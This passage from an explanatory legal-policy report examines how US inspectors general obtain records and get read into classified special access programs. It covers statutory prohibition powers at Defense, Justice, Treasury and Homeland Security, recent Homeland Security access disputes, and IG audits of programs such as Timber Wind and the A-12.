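The procedure still leaves the Attorney General considerable freedom. The Attorney General must judge whether access is "likely" to cause a "serious threat." The Act provides no appeal to a court and no rule for what happens if the Attorney General misses the 15-day deadline. If the Attorney General uses all the time allowed, Congress will learn of a denial about 45 days after the request arrived.

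The Justice Department's IG is exempt from this procedure, so the general right of access covers that IG's requests for grand jury material. The office that lost the 2015 dispute therefore has a stronger claim to this material than any other IG's office. The exemption makes sense because the Attorney General would otherwise rule on requests for evidence about the Attorney General's own prosecutors. The Attorney General's prohibition power still applies, however.

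### How section 6 extended the prohibition power

When Congress gave the Justice Department an IG in 1988, it also gave the Attorney General power to stop some of the IG's work. OLC's 2015 opinion says Congress did this because much of the department's work is sensitive. The heads of Defense, Treasury and Homeland Security have similar powers.

Before 2016, these provisions let the department head stop an audit, investigation or subpoena, but they did not mention access to records. Section 5 recognizes only laws that expressly limit access, so an IG might have argued that a power to stop audits did not qualify. That argument might have failed, because OLC had already concluded that the Attorney General's power fit the rider's similar exception. Section 6 removed the doubt by letting the department head also prohibit an IG "from accessing information" of the listed kinds. It made a parallel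 change for the IGs of certain intelligence agencies.

The amendment also made the power easier to use, because withholding a single file while the audit continues is easier for a Secretary to defend than stopping the whole audit. The IG may then have to publish conclusions without knowing whether that file would have changed them.

Section 6 also gave the Secretary of Energy a new power to keep the department's IG from seeing intelligence, nuclear safeguards information, and Restricted Data (a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and materials). The Secretary must first determine that this is necessary to protect national security or prevent significant harm to it. The IG is entitled to written reasons within seven days and must send Congress a statement within 30 days of receiving them. The section covers only access to information and does not let the Secretary stop an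 audit outright.

### What each department head can block

The provisions for Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security all place the IG under the department head's "authority, direction, and control" for audits, investigations and subpoenas that require certain sensitive information. The head can prohibit the work, or access to the information, after making a specified finding.

| Department and who decides | Sensitive information covered | Finding needed for a prohibition | What Congress receives, and when |
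| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense (section 408): Secretary of Defense | Sensitive operational plans; intelligence; counterintelligence; other Defense units' ongoing criminal investigations related to national security; other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security | Necessary to preserve US national security interests | A statement from the IG within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 days |
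| Justice (section 413): Attorney General | Ongoing civil or criminal investigations or proceedings; undercover operations; confidential sources; intelligence or counterintelligence; other serious threats to national security | Necessary to prevent disclosure of the listed information or significant impairment of national interests | A copy of the Attorney General's written reasons, within 30 days after the IG receives them |
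| Treasury (section 412): Secretary of the Treasury | Ongoing criminal investigations or proceedings; undercover operations; confidential sources; policy deliberations that could significantly affect the economy or markets; intelligence or counterintelligence; other serious threats to national security or to people and property under Secret Service protection | Same as Justice | A copy of the Secretary's written reasons, within 30 days after the IG receives them |
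| Homeland Security (section 417): Secretary of Homeland Security | Intelligence, counterintelligence or counterterrorism; ongoing criminal investigations or proceedings; undercover operations; confidential sources; matters that the Secretary judges a serious threat to people or property under Secret Service protection; other serious threats to national security | Necessary to prevent disclosure of the listed information, to preserve national security, or to prevent significant impairment of US interests | The Secretary's written reasons, which the IG must get within 7 days, and the IG's response, within 30 days after that |

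The department head makes the decision in all four cases. A SAP manager, bureau chief or general counsel who turns away an auditor is not exercising this power. The Secretary of State can also create SAPs, but these sections do not give the Secretary a comparable power.

The Secretary of Defense has to meet the narrowest test. Under the U.S. Code, the information must be of a listed kind, and the Secretary must also find that the prohibition is necessary for national security. The Attorney General's test is close to circular, because the prohibition need only be necessary "to prevent the disclosure" of listed information. OLC read this as a way to withhold sensitive information to which the IG would otherwise be entitled, so disclosure to the IG seems to count. If it does, any request by the auditors for listed information meets the test.

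Only the Secretary of Defense's section mentions prohibiting an IG from "initiating" a review, so the Secretary's power is broadest in this respect. The practical difference is small because the other department heads can stop a review as soon as it starts.

Most SAPs would probably contain information on the Defense list. A program for a planned military operation involves sensitive operational plans, and the list explicitly includes intelligence. A secret aircraft may fit neither description. The Secretary would then have to rely on the last category and conclude that disclosure would seriously threaten national security. That would not be hard to justify, since the Secretary has already found an exceptional threat to the program's information as grounds for creating it.

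The reporting rules are stricter at Homeland Security than elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code, that department's IG must tell Congress whether the IG agrees with the Secretary's decision and explain any disagreement. The Code also says the prohibition should not be read as limiting Congress's right to information. At Justice and Treasury, the department head must give the IG written reasons but has no deadline, and the IG's 30 days begin only when the reasons arrive. The Defense section does not require written reasons to the IG. Congress may wait 60 days for the Secretary's explanation, and an operation may be over by then.

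The Secretary of the Treasury may not use this power at all against the IG for tax administration. That IG has an express limit on access to tax returns, but has more independence in choosing what to investigate than IGs who are subject to the power.

### Refusals at Homeland Security without a formal prohibition

No use of the Homeland Security power is publicly known. Joseph Cuffari, the department's IG since 2019, wrote to congressional committees on March 2, 2026, that he had "never received a written notification" from any Secretary or Acting Secretary invoking it. Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached Cuffari's letter to one of his own. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) had written a month earlier that no Secretary had used the power since the department's creation. Cuffari could vouch only for his own tenure, Duckworth gave no source for the earlier years, and The Hill reported that it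 was unclear whether anyone had ever invoked the provision.

A lack of public records would not be strong evidence about the other departments. The required notices go to Congress, and none of the four sections requires anyone to publish them. A Secretary of Defense could block an audit of a SAP in classified correspondence.

In the known refusals before 2016, the Justice Department did not use this power to prohibit reviews. Attorney General Holder was instead giving the IG permission to see records. Grassley and Conyers noted in a 2014 letter, published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats, that a real prohibition would have required written reasons, with a copy sent to Congress.

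Cuffari described a similar pattern at Homeland Security. His letter listed 11 cases in which the department had unreasonably denied his office access to records or information. In the one he considered most serious, another law enforcement agency had asked his office in early 2025 to join a criminal investigation with national security implications. On April 3, his investigators requested access to a counterintelligence database run by the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Cuffari rejected the department's proposed conditions because they would have revealed details of the case to people who might be connected to it. In July the department promised access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. The IG's office obtained that authorization on September 5 but still could not get into the database.

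Cuffari reported the refusals to Secretary Kristi Noem on December 19, 2025. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied on January 30 that the IG's office had to justify its requests further under a framework of "six distinct variables". According to Cuffari, Percival cited no law that expressly limits the IG's access, and Noem had not invoked her power. If his account is right, the department had neither of the grounds for refusal that the statute allows.

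The department has a better argument on some items than on others. Percival accused the office of wanting "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to all the department's systems, which Cuffari denied. But several of the 11 complaints do concern direct access to databases. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, supplied extracts of passenger screening data but refused to let auditors into the system. Cuffari objected that his staff could not validate the extracts. That is a serious problem for an audit, but the Act guarantees access to records without specifying that auditors must be able to log in to the systems that hold them. The department's position is much weaker on the counterintelligence database, to which it gave the criminal investigators no access.

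Percival also reminded the IG's office of the Secretary's prohibition power, more than once according to Duckworth, and asked for a list of all its active work, including criminal investigations. Duckworth called the reminders an implied threat. Percival answered that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt anything, and that the list would let Noem "evaluate whether it might ever be appropriate to exercise that power", as The Hill reported. His argument has some merit, since a Secretary cannot assess an investigation she does not know about. But the power covers only certain kinds of information, the request covered everything, and the section does not require an IG to provide such a list. The list could also warn the subjects of an investigation.

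Duckworth suspected that the reminders explained why the IG's office had been slow to investigate a fatal shooting by Border Patrol agents. The timing fit her suspicion, but she offered no direct evidence, and Cuffari's letter to Congress mentioned no investigation he had dropped or delayed because of the reminders.

On March 25, 2026, after Noem had left office, Senators Welch and Blumenthal (2026) asked Cuffari whether the department's lack of cooperation was affecting any inquiry into no-bid advertising contracts she had approved. Their question shows that doubts about access can extend to subjects far removed from counterintelligence.

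The dispute also suggests that formal prohibitions may be rare because the reporting requirement makes the lawful method of refusal more embarrassing than the informal ones. A Secretary who invokes the power must give reasons within a week, and Congress then receives them with the IG's response. An official who attaches conditions to a request, or leaves it unanswered, does not have to sign anything.

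### Three requests under three versions of the law

Suppose the Justice Department's IG is auditing what the FBI spent on an arms-smuggling case. The prosecution is over, but an undercover operation that grew out of the case is still running abroad. The auditors do not suspect fraud. They ask for wiretap transcripts to check a translator's invoices, grand jury testimony in which an informant described his payments, and the undercover operation's accounts.

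| Request | 1978 Act, as extended to Justice in 1988 | 2015 opinion | 2016 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiretap transcripts | "All records" appears to include them, but the Act does not mention the wiretap law | Refused, because a routine financial audit is outside the wiretap law's exceptions | Allowed, because the wiretap law does not expressly limit IG access |
| Grand jury testimony | Also unclear from the text, though the IG's office regularly received such material before 2010 | Refused, because a routine financial audit does not help a prosecutor enforce criminal law | Allowed for this IG; most other IGs would need the Attorney General's approval |
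| Accounts of the secret operation | Allowed unless the Attorney General prohibits the audit | No change | Allowed unless the Attorney General prohibits the audit or access to the accounts |

The 2016 Act removes the obstacle that OLC's opinion had posed to routine checks. Auditors can now compare a translator's invoices with the transcripts without first suspecting fraud.

If the prosecution is still under way, the Attorney General could block all three requests, since ongoing criminal proceedings are on the Justice Department's list. The 2016 Act allows this, but an FBI employee can no longer refuse by citing a secrecy law, as one could in 2015. The Attorney General has to make a finding and put the reasons in writing, and the IG then sends a copy to Congress.

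If the auditors work for Homeland Security and its agents helped with the case, the auditors have a right to any transcripts in their own department's files, unless their Secretary prohibits access. For transcripts that only the FBI has, they have to rely on the weaker rule for requests to other agencies. Their request for the grand jury testimony goes through their Secretary to the Attorney General, who has 15 days to decide. Because the case is closed, the most likely ground for denial would be protecting the informant's identity.

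Even if the Attorney General allows access to the secret operation's accounts, the auditors may not be able to open them. If the operation is in a compartment, someone still has to read the auditors into that compartment.

### Clearances, reading in and unknown programs

The Act overrode most of OLC's 2015 decision. Except for grand jury material, which has a special rule, an agency can no longer withhold its records from its own IG by citing a secrecy law that does not mention IGs. But section 5 gives IGs a right to records. It does not mention security clearances, need to know or SAPs, and does not direct anyone to admit an IG's staff to a program.

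An IG could argue that, read literally, the 2016 Act gives an official no legal ground for refusing to read in an auditor. The need-to-know rule comes from an executive order, and the exception in section 5 covers only laws that Congress enacted. The official could reply that reading people in regulates how they handle secrets and does not deny the IG access, since the office can have the file as soon as someone who has been properly read in comes for it. The official could also argue that the President's control over classified information comes partly from the Constitution, so an ordinary statute may not displace it.

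The argument about handling is persuasive only if auditors are actually admitted. A program may fairly require them to hold clearances, sign agreements and read the file in a secure room. But if the program accepts no auditors, or takes a year to process their paperwork, these conditions amount to a refusal. The IG then has a good argument based on the word "timely," but only Congress or the department's leaders can act on it.

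Cuffari's letter describes two cases of this kind. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, his office began reviewing how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats to the people it protects. An intelligence agency outside the department approved Cuffari's access to a compartmented program with relevant information. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis normally gives the briefing required to complete that access, but it had refused to do so since September 2025. In November, a second outside agency approved members of his staff for another program, which they needed for a criminal investigation, and the same office declined to brief them.

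Cuffari called the briefing "purely ministerial", meaning that the official who conducts it has no decision to make. If so, the refusal is hard to defend, because the agencies that owned the secrets had already agreed to share them. But the 2016 Act may not help him much, because the programs belonged to other agencies and his strong right of access covers only material available to his own department. He could argue that the information is available to Homeland Security because its intelligence office is the channel to those agencies. However, the statute does not define "available", and that office was refusing to read him in.

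The Act also does not help an IG who does not know a program exists. The grand jury procedure begins when an IG submits a request. A department head can use the prohibition power only after the IG "has decided" to pursue a matter or seek the information. The 30-day notice to Congress comes after the IG has reported a refusal.

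## How Defense Department inspectors get into special access programs

The Inspector General Act doesn't cover reading an auditor in to a SAP, but the Defense Department's internal rules do. The IG's office wrote one of them, Instruction 7050.03, *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024), which covers what the IG's staff may see. Robert Storch, the IG at the time, approved it. Two months earlier, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had approved Directive 5205.07 and Instruction 5205.11, which govern SAPs themselves. The paperwork for admitting people is in the department's Manual 5205.07, *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025).

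An auditor has to satisfy both the IG's rules and the SAP rules. The access instruction does not cite the SAP directive or the SAP instruction, and neither of them cites it. None of the three specifies which prevails in a conflict. The department has used the secondary title Department of War since September 2025, but according to the DoW Office of Inspector General, the title does not change the IG's legal authorities.

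### What the access instruction promises

The IG's staff must have timely access to all records that any part of the department has about the programs under the IG's responsibility, "regardless of classification". This includes privileged material, such as a Navy lawyer's advice on a contract, but not privileged material that the department itself cannot see, such as a sailor's conversations with a defense lawyer. Giving privileged records to the IG does not waive the privilege, so officials have less reason to fear that the records will become open to everyone else.

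No official, employee, contractor or service member may deny the IG's staff these records except under the exceptions in the IG statute. Only the Secretary of Defense can use the broadest exception, the prohibition power, which covers matters such as operational plans and intelligence. As the instruction is worded, even the Deputy Secretary cannot use it.

The IG must ensure that staff who request classified records have the proper "security clearance and access", and those staff can get copies only after both have been validated. The department's components (major parts such as the Navy) must grant requests from staff who are "eligible to receive" the records under security policy. For a SAP, eligibility includes being read in.

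The rule that only the Secretary may deny access clearly applies to records, but much less clearly to an auditor's admission to a program.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an auditor in the IG's office wants to know why the Navy kept paying for an underwater drone that failed its sea trials. The drone belongs to an acknowledged SAP, so she can name it in a request.

An inspector needs a Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the program, and enrollment in continuous vetting, which checks for new security concerns about people who hold clearances. She also fills out a pre-screening questionnaire, which stays current for 365 days, and becomes subject to random counterintelligence polygraphs.

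Under the security manual, only a person who is already in a program may nominate someone else for it, so an inspector who wants to audit a drone program cannot nominate herself. If a colleague in the IG's office is in the program, that colleague can complete the program access request (DD Form 2835) and explain why the inspector needs to know about the drone. Otherwise, she needs an outside sponsor, most likely someone who works for the program she wants to audit or for the office that will handle her request.

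The access instruction requires the IG's staff to send the form to the SAP central office. The manual then sets out a review that applies to all requests:

1. A personnel vetting official checks that the package is complete and that her clearance is valid. This official can recommend a closer look but cannot reject her.
2. The program's security officer validates her need to know. If her questionnaire contains a "yes" answer that could count against her, the program's government manager makes that determination, and the security officer assesses the risk.
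3. The access approval authority makes the decision.
4. If the answer is yes, she signs an agreement that covers the program and receives a briefing on what it protects and how to safeguard it.

The manual has no separate process for IG requests. Unless the central office makes its own arrangements, the people who run the drone program will help decide whether the auditor needs to see it. The manual does bar components from adding requirements to the nomination package without an exception from the under secretary for intelligence and security.

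Once she is in the program, the IG's office confirms to the Navy that she has the required clearance and access, and she requests the test reports and invoices. The Navy can provide originals or copies. If it objects, the Secretary of the Navy, as head of the component, must send the IG a written objection. The IG then forwards it to the Secretary of Defense, who decides.

### The timetable

The access instruction gives the component head 15 workdays from the request to object, and the IG 15 workdays from the objection to send it on. If the Navy had received the auditor's request on Monday, March 2, 2026, the latest dates would have been as follows:

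| Date | Event | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2 | The Navy receives the request for records | None |
| March 23 | The Secretary of the Navy objects in writing to the IG | 15 workdays |
| April 13 | The IG sends the objection to the Secretary of Defense | 15 more workdays |
| May 13 | The IG notifies Congress that the records are still missing | 30 calendar days after the IG reports the refusal to the Secretary |
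| No date | The Secretary of Defense decides | None |

Six weeks can therefore pass before the objection reaches the Secretary, who can rule on it, and federal holidays would lengthen the wait. The IG controls half of that time. If the IG forwarded the objection on the day it arrived, the Secretary would have it within three weeks of the request.

The access instruction sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer an objection. The IG statute has deadlines for telling Congress about a prohibition, but they begin only when the Secretary prohibits something, and leaving an objection unanswered is not a prohibition. The May 13 date in the table comes from the notice rule that Congress added in December 2022. This date is based on the assumption that the IG treats the Navy's objection as a refusal and reports it to the Secretary when forwarding it. The rule may bring the matter to Congress's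 attention, but it does not require the Secretary to answer.

The earlier stage, when the auditor is waiting to get into the program, also has no limit in days. The manual calls the nomination process "timely", but its nomination rules do not specify how long any official may take. The IG could argue that the 15 workdays begin when the central office receives the form, because the access instruction has staff submit it "when they request access to" SAP records, which would make it part of the records request. But the objection procedure covers requests from staff who are already eligible, and the auditor is not eligible until someone reads her in. The text therefore fits somewhat better with the reading that the 15 workdays do not cover nomination, which leaves the part of the process most likely to cause delay without a deadline.

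### Who can approve an auditor

The Department of Defense's 2024 SAP instruction divides SAPs into two groups with different rules for approving access. Joint Force Integration SAPs are for sharing across the military, and component heads can delegate approval to the "lowest practical echelon". Strategic Enabler SAPs protect capabilities that call for tighter limits on sharing, and approval stays with a component's own SAP office or the program manager. The IG's office is itself a component, so its staff fall under the same access rules as staff from other components. A program manager could therefore decide whether an IG auditor gets access to that manager's own program.

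Sending the form to the central office helps the IG because the office's director can approve entry to any of the department's SAPs, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has expressly withheld that authority. With the director's approval, an auditor can get in even if the drone's manager would rather keep the auditor out.

An inspector admitted to an umbrella program normally inherits access to the compartments and sub-compartments beneath it. One approval for an undersea warfare umbrella, if one exists, could therefore give her access to the drone program and dozens of others. Under the security manual, people admitted at an umbrella or "oversight level" may simply be told where to find the protected information, without a review of each part.

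Inheritance has gaps, and some of them fall where an auditor would want to look:

- **New projects.** Officials normally put newly protected information in a separate umbrella, the Transitional Repository, while they decide where it belongs. It can stay there for 210 days, or longer with a waiver. An auditor with access only to the undersea umbrella would not inherit access to it.
- **Closed programs.** When the department archives a SAP, all inherited access ends. Only certain SAP offices keep access, and they may admit others "as necessary to inform current activities". An audit of a drone that the Navy has already abandoned is an awkward fit, although the IG can answer that the audit is itself a current activity.
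- **Waived programs.** Members of Congress with access to an umbrella do not get its waived sub-compartments. The general rule on inheritance contains no such exclusion, so an auditor would inherit them unless the director has made an exception. The director may well have done so.

A waiver limits reports to Congress. The SAP instruction does not exclude the IG from waived programs, but fewer people can approve access to them. A component's SAP director can delegate approval authority for waived programs only to a deputy or an alternate designee, but can delegate it to the office's staff for other Strategic Enabler programs.

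The Deputy Secretary also approves a list each year of positions whose holders have access to every SAP. The SAP instruction does not name those positions. If the IG and a few senior auditors are on the list, the office always has someone who can nominate colleagues and has little trouble finding a sponsor. Otherwise, the IG depends on sponsors elsewhere in the department. Quotas can be another obstacle, because the manual lets component SAP offices limit the number of people with access to a program. Even the program's own security and computer staff count toward a quota, and the manual does not exempt auditors.

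### When disapproval amounts to refusal

An approving official can disapprove a nominee for failing an eligibility requirement, for lacking a need to know, or because of a particular risk to the program. The official must explain the decision on the form. The nominator can add justification and resubmit the nomination, but it goes to the same component SAP office. The nomination rules provide no appeal to the Secretary of Defense.

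The Department of Defense's 2024 SAP directive places the director of the central office under the Deputy Secretary's "authority, direction, and control". The Deputy Secretary also approves SAPs for new kinds of protected information and chairs the committee that oversees all SAPs. The IG is not a member of that committee. This is probably right for an office that must stay out of running programs, but it means that the IG does not learn of new SAPs at the committee's meetings. If the central office keeps an auditor out, it blocks an audit that the Deputy Secretary, to whom it reports, has no power to prohibit.

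Whether this breaks the access instruction depends on the reason. If the central office turns the auditor down because of her ties to a foreign government, the IG can send someone else and still has access to the records. If it turns her down because she has no need to know, it would presumably turn down her replacement too. The IG has already decided that the audit requires these records, so an official who disagrees is denying them to the IG's office, which only the Secretary may do.

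The better reading is that officials may screen the IG's auditors for security risks but may not reject the audit. The department could respond that the executive order on classification makes need to know a condition for everyone, and that the access instruction itself requires the IG's staff to have proper access first. The words can fairly be read that way, but the rule about the Secretary would then have little effect in SAPs, since any approving official could block an audit without a finding, a signature from the Secretary or a report to Congress.

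An IG who takes this view can treat a finding of no need to know as a component's objection and send it to the Secretary in writing. The Secretary would then have to let the auditor in, use the prohibition power openly, or leave a written complaint unanswered. This works less well against delay, because an office that never acts on the form has not disapproved anybody or given a reason that the IG could forward. Neither the access instruction nor the 2024 SAP policy requires the central office to report how many IG requests it turned down or how long they took.

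There are serious security reasons for central approval. The SAP directive limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary" because anyone with access can leak information, carelessly or on purpose. Auditors pose a particular risk because they work across programs that the department deliberately keeps apart, so a foreign service that recruited one auditor could learn about many weapons at once. A single office can track how much each person already knows and keep one reliable list of who has been read in, which investigators will need if something leaks.

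Central approval can help the IG, since without it the auditor might have to persuade each program manager separately. Security is a strong reason for one office to check, brief and keep track of auditors, but a much weaker reason for that office to judge whether an audit is worth doing, because the number of people "necessary" for oversight depends on what the IG is trying to find out.

### What changed between 2010 and 2024

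Auditors started from a better position under the older rules. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013) said that eligible employees with audit, investigative or oversight duties for SAPs "must be deemed to have need to know". They were to receive "effective and sufficient access" when an access approval authority determined that their duties required it.

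The second part of the rule limited the first. An official could not dispute that the drone auditor had a need to know, but could still decide that her work did not require access to a particular compartment. Even so, she no longer had to prove that auditing was a good enough reason for access, and the dispute was about how much she should see.

The 2024 SAP instruction and directive do not include that rule. They also omit a requirement in the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010) that the IG keep a "sufficient dedicated cadre of SAP-trained personnel" for inspections, investigations, evaluations and audits.

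| Subject | Rules of 2010 and 2013 | Rules of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' need to know | Presumed for eligible people with oversight duties; the approving official decided what access was necessary | Decided person by person; contributing to oversight is an accepted reason for access |
| The IG's own SAP duties | Keep a dedicated group of SAP-trained staff | None listed |
| Limit on numbers | The minimum necessary "for execution of the program" | The minimum necessary |
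| Exceptions to inherited access | Component SAP offices could approve them | Only the central office's director can |
| IG access to records | "Expeditious and unrestricted" | "Timely" |

Staff who are already in a program can nominate colleagues, so an office with a standing cadre of such staff rarely needs a sponsor. The IG can still maintain a cadre, but now that the cadre rule is gone, the office can no longer cite a department directive requiring one when it asks for money or for places in a program.

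The omission looks like the result of an edit that cut a long list, and it was probably not aimed at the IG. The 2010 directive also required the Missile Defense Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and several other organizations to keep trained staff for SAPs, and the 2024 directive dropped those duties too. The directive still has the director of operational test and evaluation choose SAPs for oversight. The SAP instruction still requires the officials in charge of SAPs to keep a "dedicated cadre" for security, audit and compliance, so the programs' own chain of command has an explicit duty to keep audit staff that the independent IG lacks.

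Some changes are neutral or even help inspectors. The 2013 instruction limited access to the number of people needed to execute a program, a standard that engineers meet more easily than auditors, and the 2024 directive removed that wording. The central office now decides exceptions to inherited access, so the Navy's SAP office can no longer exclude a compartment from an umbrella program on its own.

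The change in the last row of the table matters less than it seems to. The Department of Defense (2013) issued the previous access instruction that March, and the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* quoted its provision for "expeditious and unrestricted access". But the same sentence made copies conditional on "appropriate security clearances and access", as the current version does. The word "unrestricted" alone never got the IG's staff into a SAP. The current word, "timely", has the advantage of matching the statute, so an IG who complains of delay can cite both the instruction and the statute.

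The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list of manuals that includes revisions up to July 10, 2026, shows the security manual still in force, with no changes listed. Washington Headquarters Services' list of new and amended rules for mid-January to early May 2026 does not include the access instruction, SAP instruction or SAP directive. They could have been revised during the rest of 2025 or 2026, which that list does not cover.

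### How complaints get out of a program

People who already have access to a SAP can report problems in it, but the Department of Defense's security manual restricts how they do so. They may not use the ordinary channels for reporting fraud, waste, abuse and corruption for these complaints, and must use "only those" channels and phone numbers that the security director of the component's SAP office provides.

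A separate channel makes sense because a mechanic who called a public hotline about the drone might describe it over an open line to an operator who had not been read in. If the program were unacknowledged, even saying its name could disclose a secret. To protect people who report, the manual also requires every SAP facility to display the approved contact information conspicuously, and it lets anyone report without consulting management or getting its approval.

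The security director, however, works for the office that manages the component's SAPs. The manual's paragraph on complaints does not specify who must answer the phone or require anyone to pass reports to the IG. The arrangement can work well if the poster in the drone workshop lists the number of an IG investigator who is in the program. If it lists someone in the Navy's SAP office, the IG may hear about a complaint only if that office chooses to share it. Read literally, the rule would even stop the mechanic from calling an IG investigator who is in the program but whose number is not on the list.

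Another rule could alert the people under investigation. The manual requires personnel to report administrative investigations or inquiries that may involve a SAP to the component's SAP office and the central office. People in the program must also notify a security officer, manager or commander within 48 hours of becoming aware of "allegations, investigations, or proceedings". These provisions appear under the heading of litigation and public proceedings, so they may be aimed mainly at lawsuits, but they contain no exception for the IG. A mechanic who gives an interview to an IG investigator on Monday could reasonably conclude that she has to tell the program's manager by Wednesday.

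The 2013 SAP instruction required component SAP directors to notify criminal investigators with access to the program about criminal matters. The 2024 instruction does not repeat that requirement.

### Access for Congress and the Government Accountability Office

Under the Department of Defense's SAP instruction, members of the defense committees get access to programs that are not waived without having to justify it for each program. The central office fills out the access form for them. Each committee can usually have one professional staff member from each party with access, and the four party leaders in Congress can each nominate one more staff member for access to all the department's SAPs. Members' personal staff do not get access.

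Members of Congress without a seat on the relevant committees can ask for access to programs that are not waived. The central office's director consults the chair and ranking member of the defense committee in the member's chamber, and if either objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. The nomination rules do not give IG auditors a similar way to reach the Secretary or Deputy Secretary after an objection.

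The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does work closer to an IG's. Approving officials "may" admit its eligible staff for specific projects. The central office's director must first consult the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees, unless a law has already assigned GAO the work. GAO therefore needs either political support or a statute for each project. The IG needs neither and has a much stronger claim to the records, but the SAP rules do not admit the IG automatically, whereas they do admit members of the defense committees that way.

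The rules also affect what an IG can do with the findings. Department employees who are in a SAP must notify the Deputy Secretary's central SAP office, and coordinate with it, when they intend to brief members of Congress on SAP material. The SAP instruction does not exempt the IG from these requirements, so an IG who planned to tell a committee about waste in the drone program would have to alert the office first. Employees apparently do not need the director's approval, as contractors do.

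## What inspectors found inside special access programs

The Defense Department's IG has entered many SAPs and criticized how they were run, although officials have several ways to keep auditors out. Much of the public evidence dates from the early 1990s, when Congress was losing patience with programs that the Pentagon could not count. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) found that the department had no clear definition of a SAP and no office that knew about all of them, and that for security reasons it had avoided making a complete list. Officials also justified SAP status by citing a program's sensitivity, without showing that normal security would be inadequate.

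### Timber Wind

Timber Wind was a plan to build a rocket engine powered by a nuclear reactor. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile defense agency, ran it as an unacknowledged SAP and spent $131 million on it, according to GAO's *Space Nuclear Propulsion* (1992). The secret was not especially closely held. Aftergood (2009) recalled in *Nozette and Nuclear Rocketry* that the program's master access list had several hundred names.

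Steven Aftergood was studying reactor safety for the Federation of American Scientists in 1991 when he learned of Timber Wind from documents someone mailed him. FCW's *A career as a secrecy watchdog* (2006) says he interviewed officials, including the department's IG, and became convinced that the military was hiding the program mostly to avoid public controversy. The IG's office audited the program and reported in December 1992.

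According to FCW, the IG found that the department had overclassified Timber Wind and that this had limited debate about missile defense technology. "Overclassified" could refer to the classification level, the SAP controls, or both. The finding does not prove Aftergood's theory about the motive, since officials can overclassify out of caution.

The department then increased its oversight of SAPs and changed how it approved and ended them. FCW credits Aftergood's investigation for these changes, so the audit's contribution is unclear. The missile defense agency had already ended Timber Wind in fiscal year 1991, so the audit did not end the program. The Air Force had taken over the work under a new name, Space Nuclear Thermal Propulsion, and requested about $38.9 million for 1993.

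There may have been a second, secret successor. In early 1993 the Federation of American Scientists' *POW/MIA Secrecy*, an issue of Aftergood's bulletin, reported traces of an unacknowledged Air Force rocket program called Lofty Thunder. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny its existence. The bulletin presented this as confirmation, but it is weak evidence because the rules for unacknowledged programs require a refusal to comment.

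Congress later had the IG look into similar questions about the B-21 bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Inspector General Reviewing B-21 Secrecy* reported that the review was to determine whether the program was too secretive. The Air Force had argued that adversaries could use details such as the bomber's cost to work out its capabilities.

### The A-12

The Navy ran the A-12 Avenger II, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, as a SAP from the beginning. The DoD Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) is unusually informative because the office published it unclassified, with its correspondence attached.

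In January 1988 the Navy signed a contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, with a ceiling price of $4.777 billion and a first flight scheduled for June 1990. In April 1990, after a review of major aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the A-12 would continue and fly in early 1991. On May 31 the Navy ordered six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that development would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

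Representative Andy Ireland asked the IG's office in June how Cheney had ended up with wrong information. In October Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, requested a quick audit of the overruns. The IG's staff interviewed senior Pentagon officials and cost analysts, and examined records at both contractors' plants and at the Navy's program office. In their report, they thanked those involved for cooperating and mentioned no refusals. But by then the program was in public trouble and a powerful committee chair wanted answers, so an auditor on a routine visit might have received less cooperation.

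The contractors sent monthly cost reports to the Navy's program manager, who forwarded them each quarter to the Secretary of Defense's office. Officials there kept them under SAP procedures. Gaylord Christle, a senior cost official in that office, first got access to them in late March 1990, when his superiors asked him to analyze several SAPs. He compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage. Within a day or two he concluded that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late. The Pentagon's research director later objected that the analysis had not assessed the schedule. Christle told the IG's staff that the problems were easy to see in the data.

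Secrecy had therefore kept the figures from someone who could interpret them almost immediately, but it does not explain how officials then handled Christle's estimate. John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, heard the estimate on April 4 but considered it out of line with existing data, and he regarded Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Officials mentioned the estimate to Cheney at briefings without emphasizing it, and Betti's April 17 memo to Cheney gave the contractors' views but left out his own staff's conclusions.

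A Navy cost analyst had already noted a possible overrun of about $200 million in July 1989. That October, the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun in a draft budget decision, but withdrew the draft after Betti and the Secretary of the Navy disagreed with it. The IG found no evidence that anyone had intentionally suppressed Christle's work, but concluded that Betti had failed to show the necessary skepticism.

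Investigators and journalists gave different weight to secrecy in explaining the A-12's problems. Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer who led a separate inquiry, concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. The IG adopted his recommendations in full. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists "excessive secrecy" among the causes, saying that it kept Cheney's and the Navy Secretary's staff away and that officials abandoned standard reporting procedures. These accounts are compatible, because controls are easier to neglect when few people can notice. But some of the neglect was by government contract staff and auditors at the plants, who failed to catch $227 million in overpayments that the Navy later recovered.

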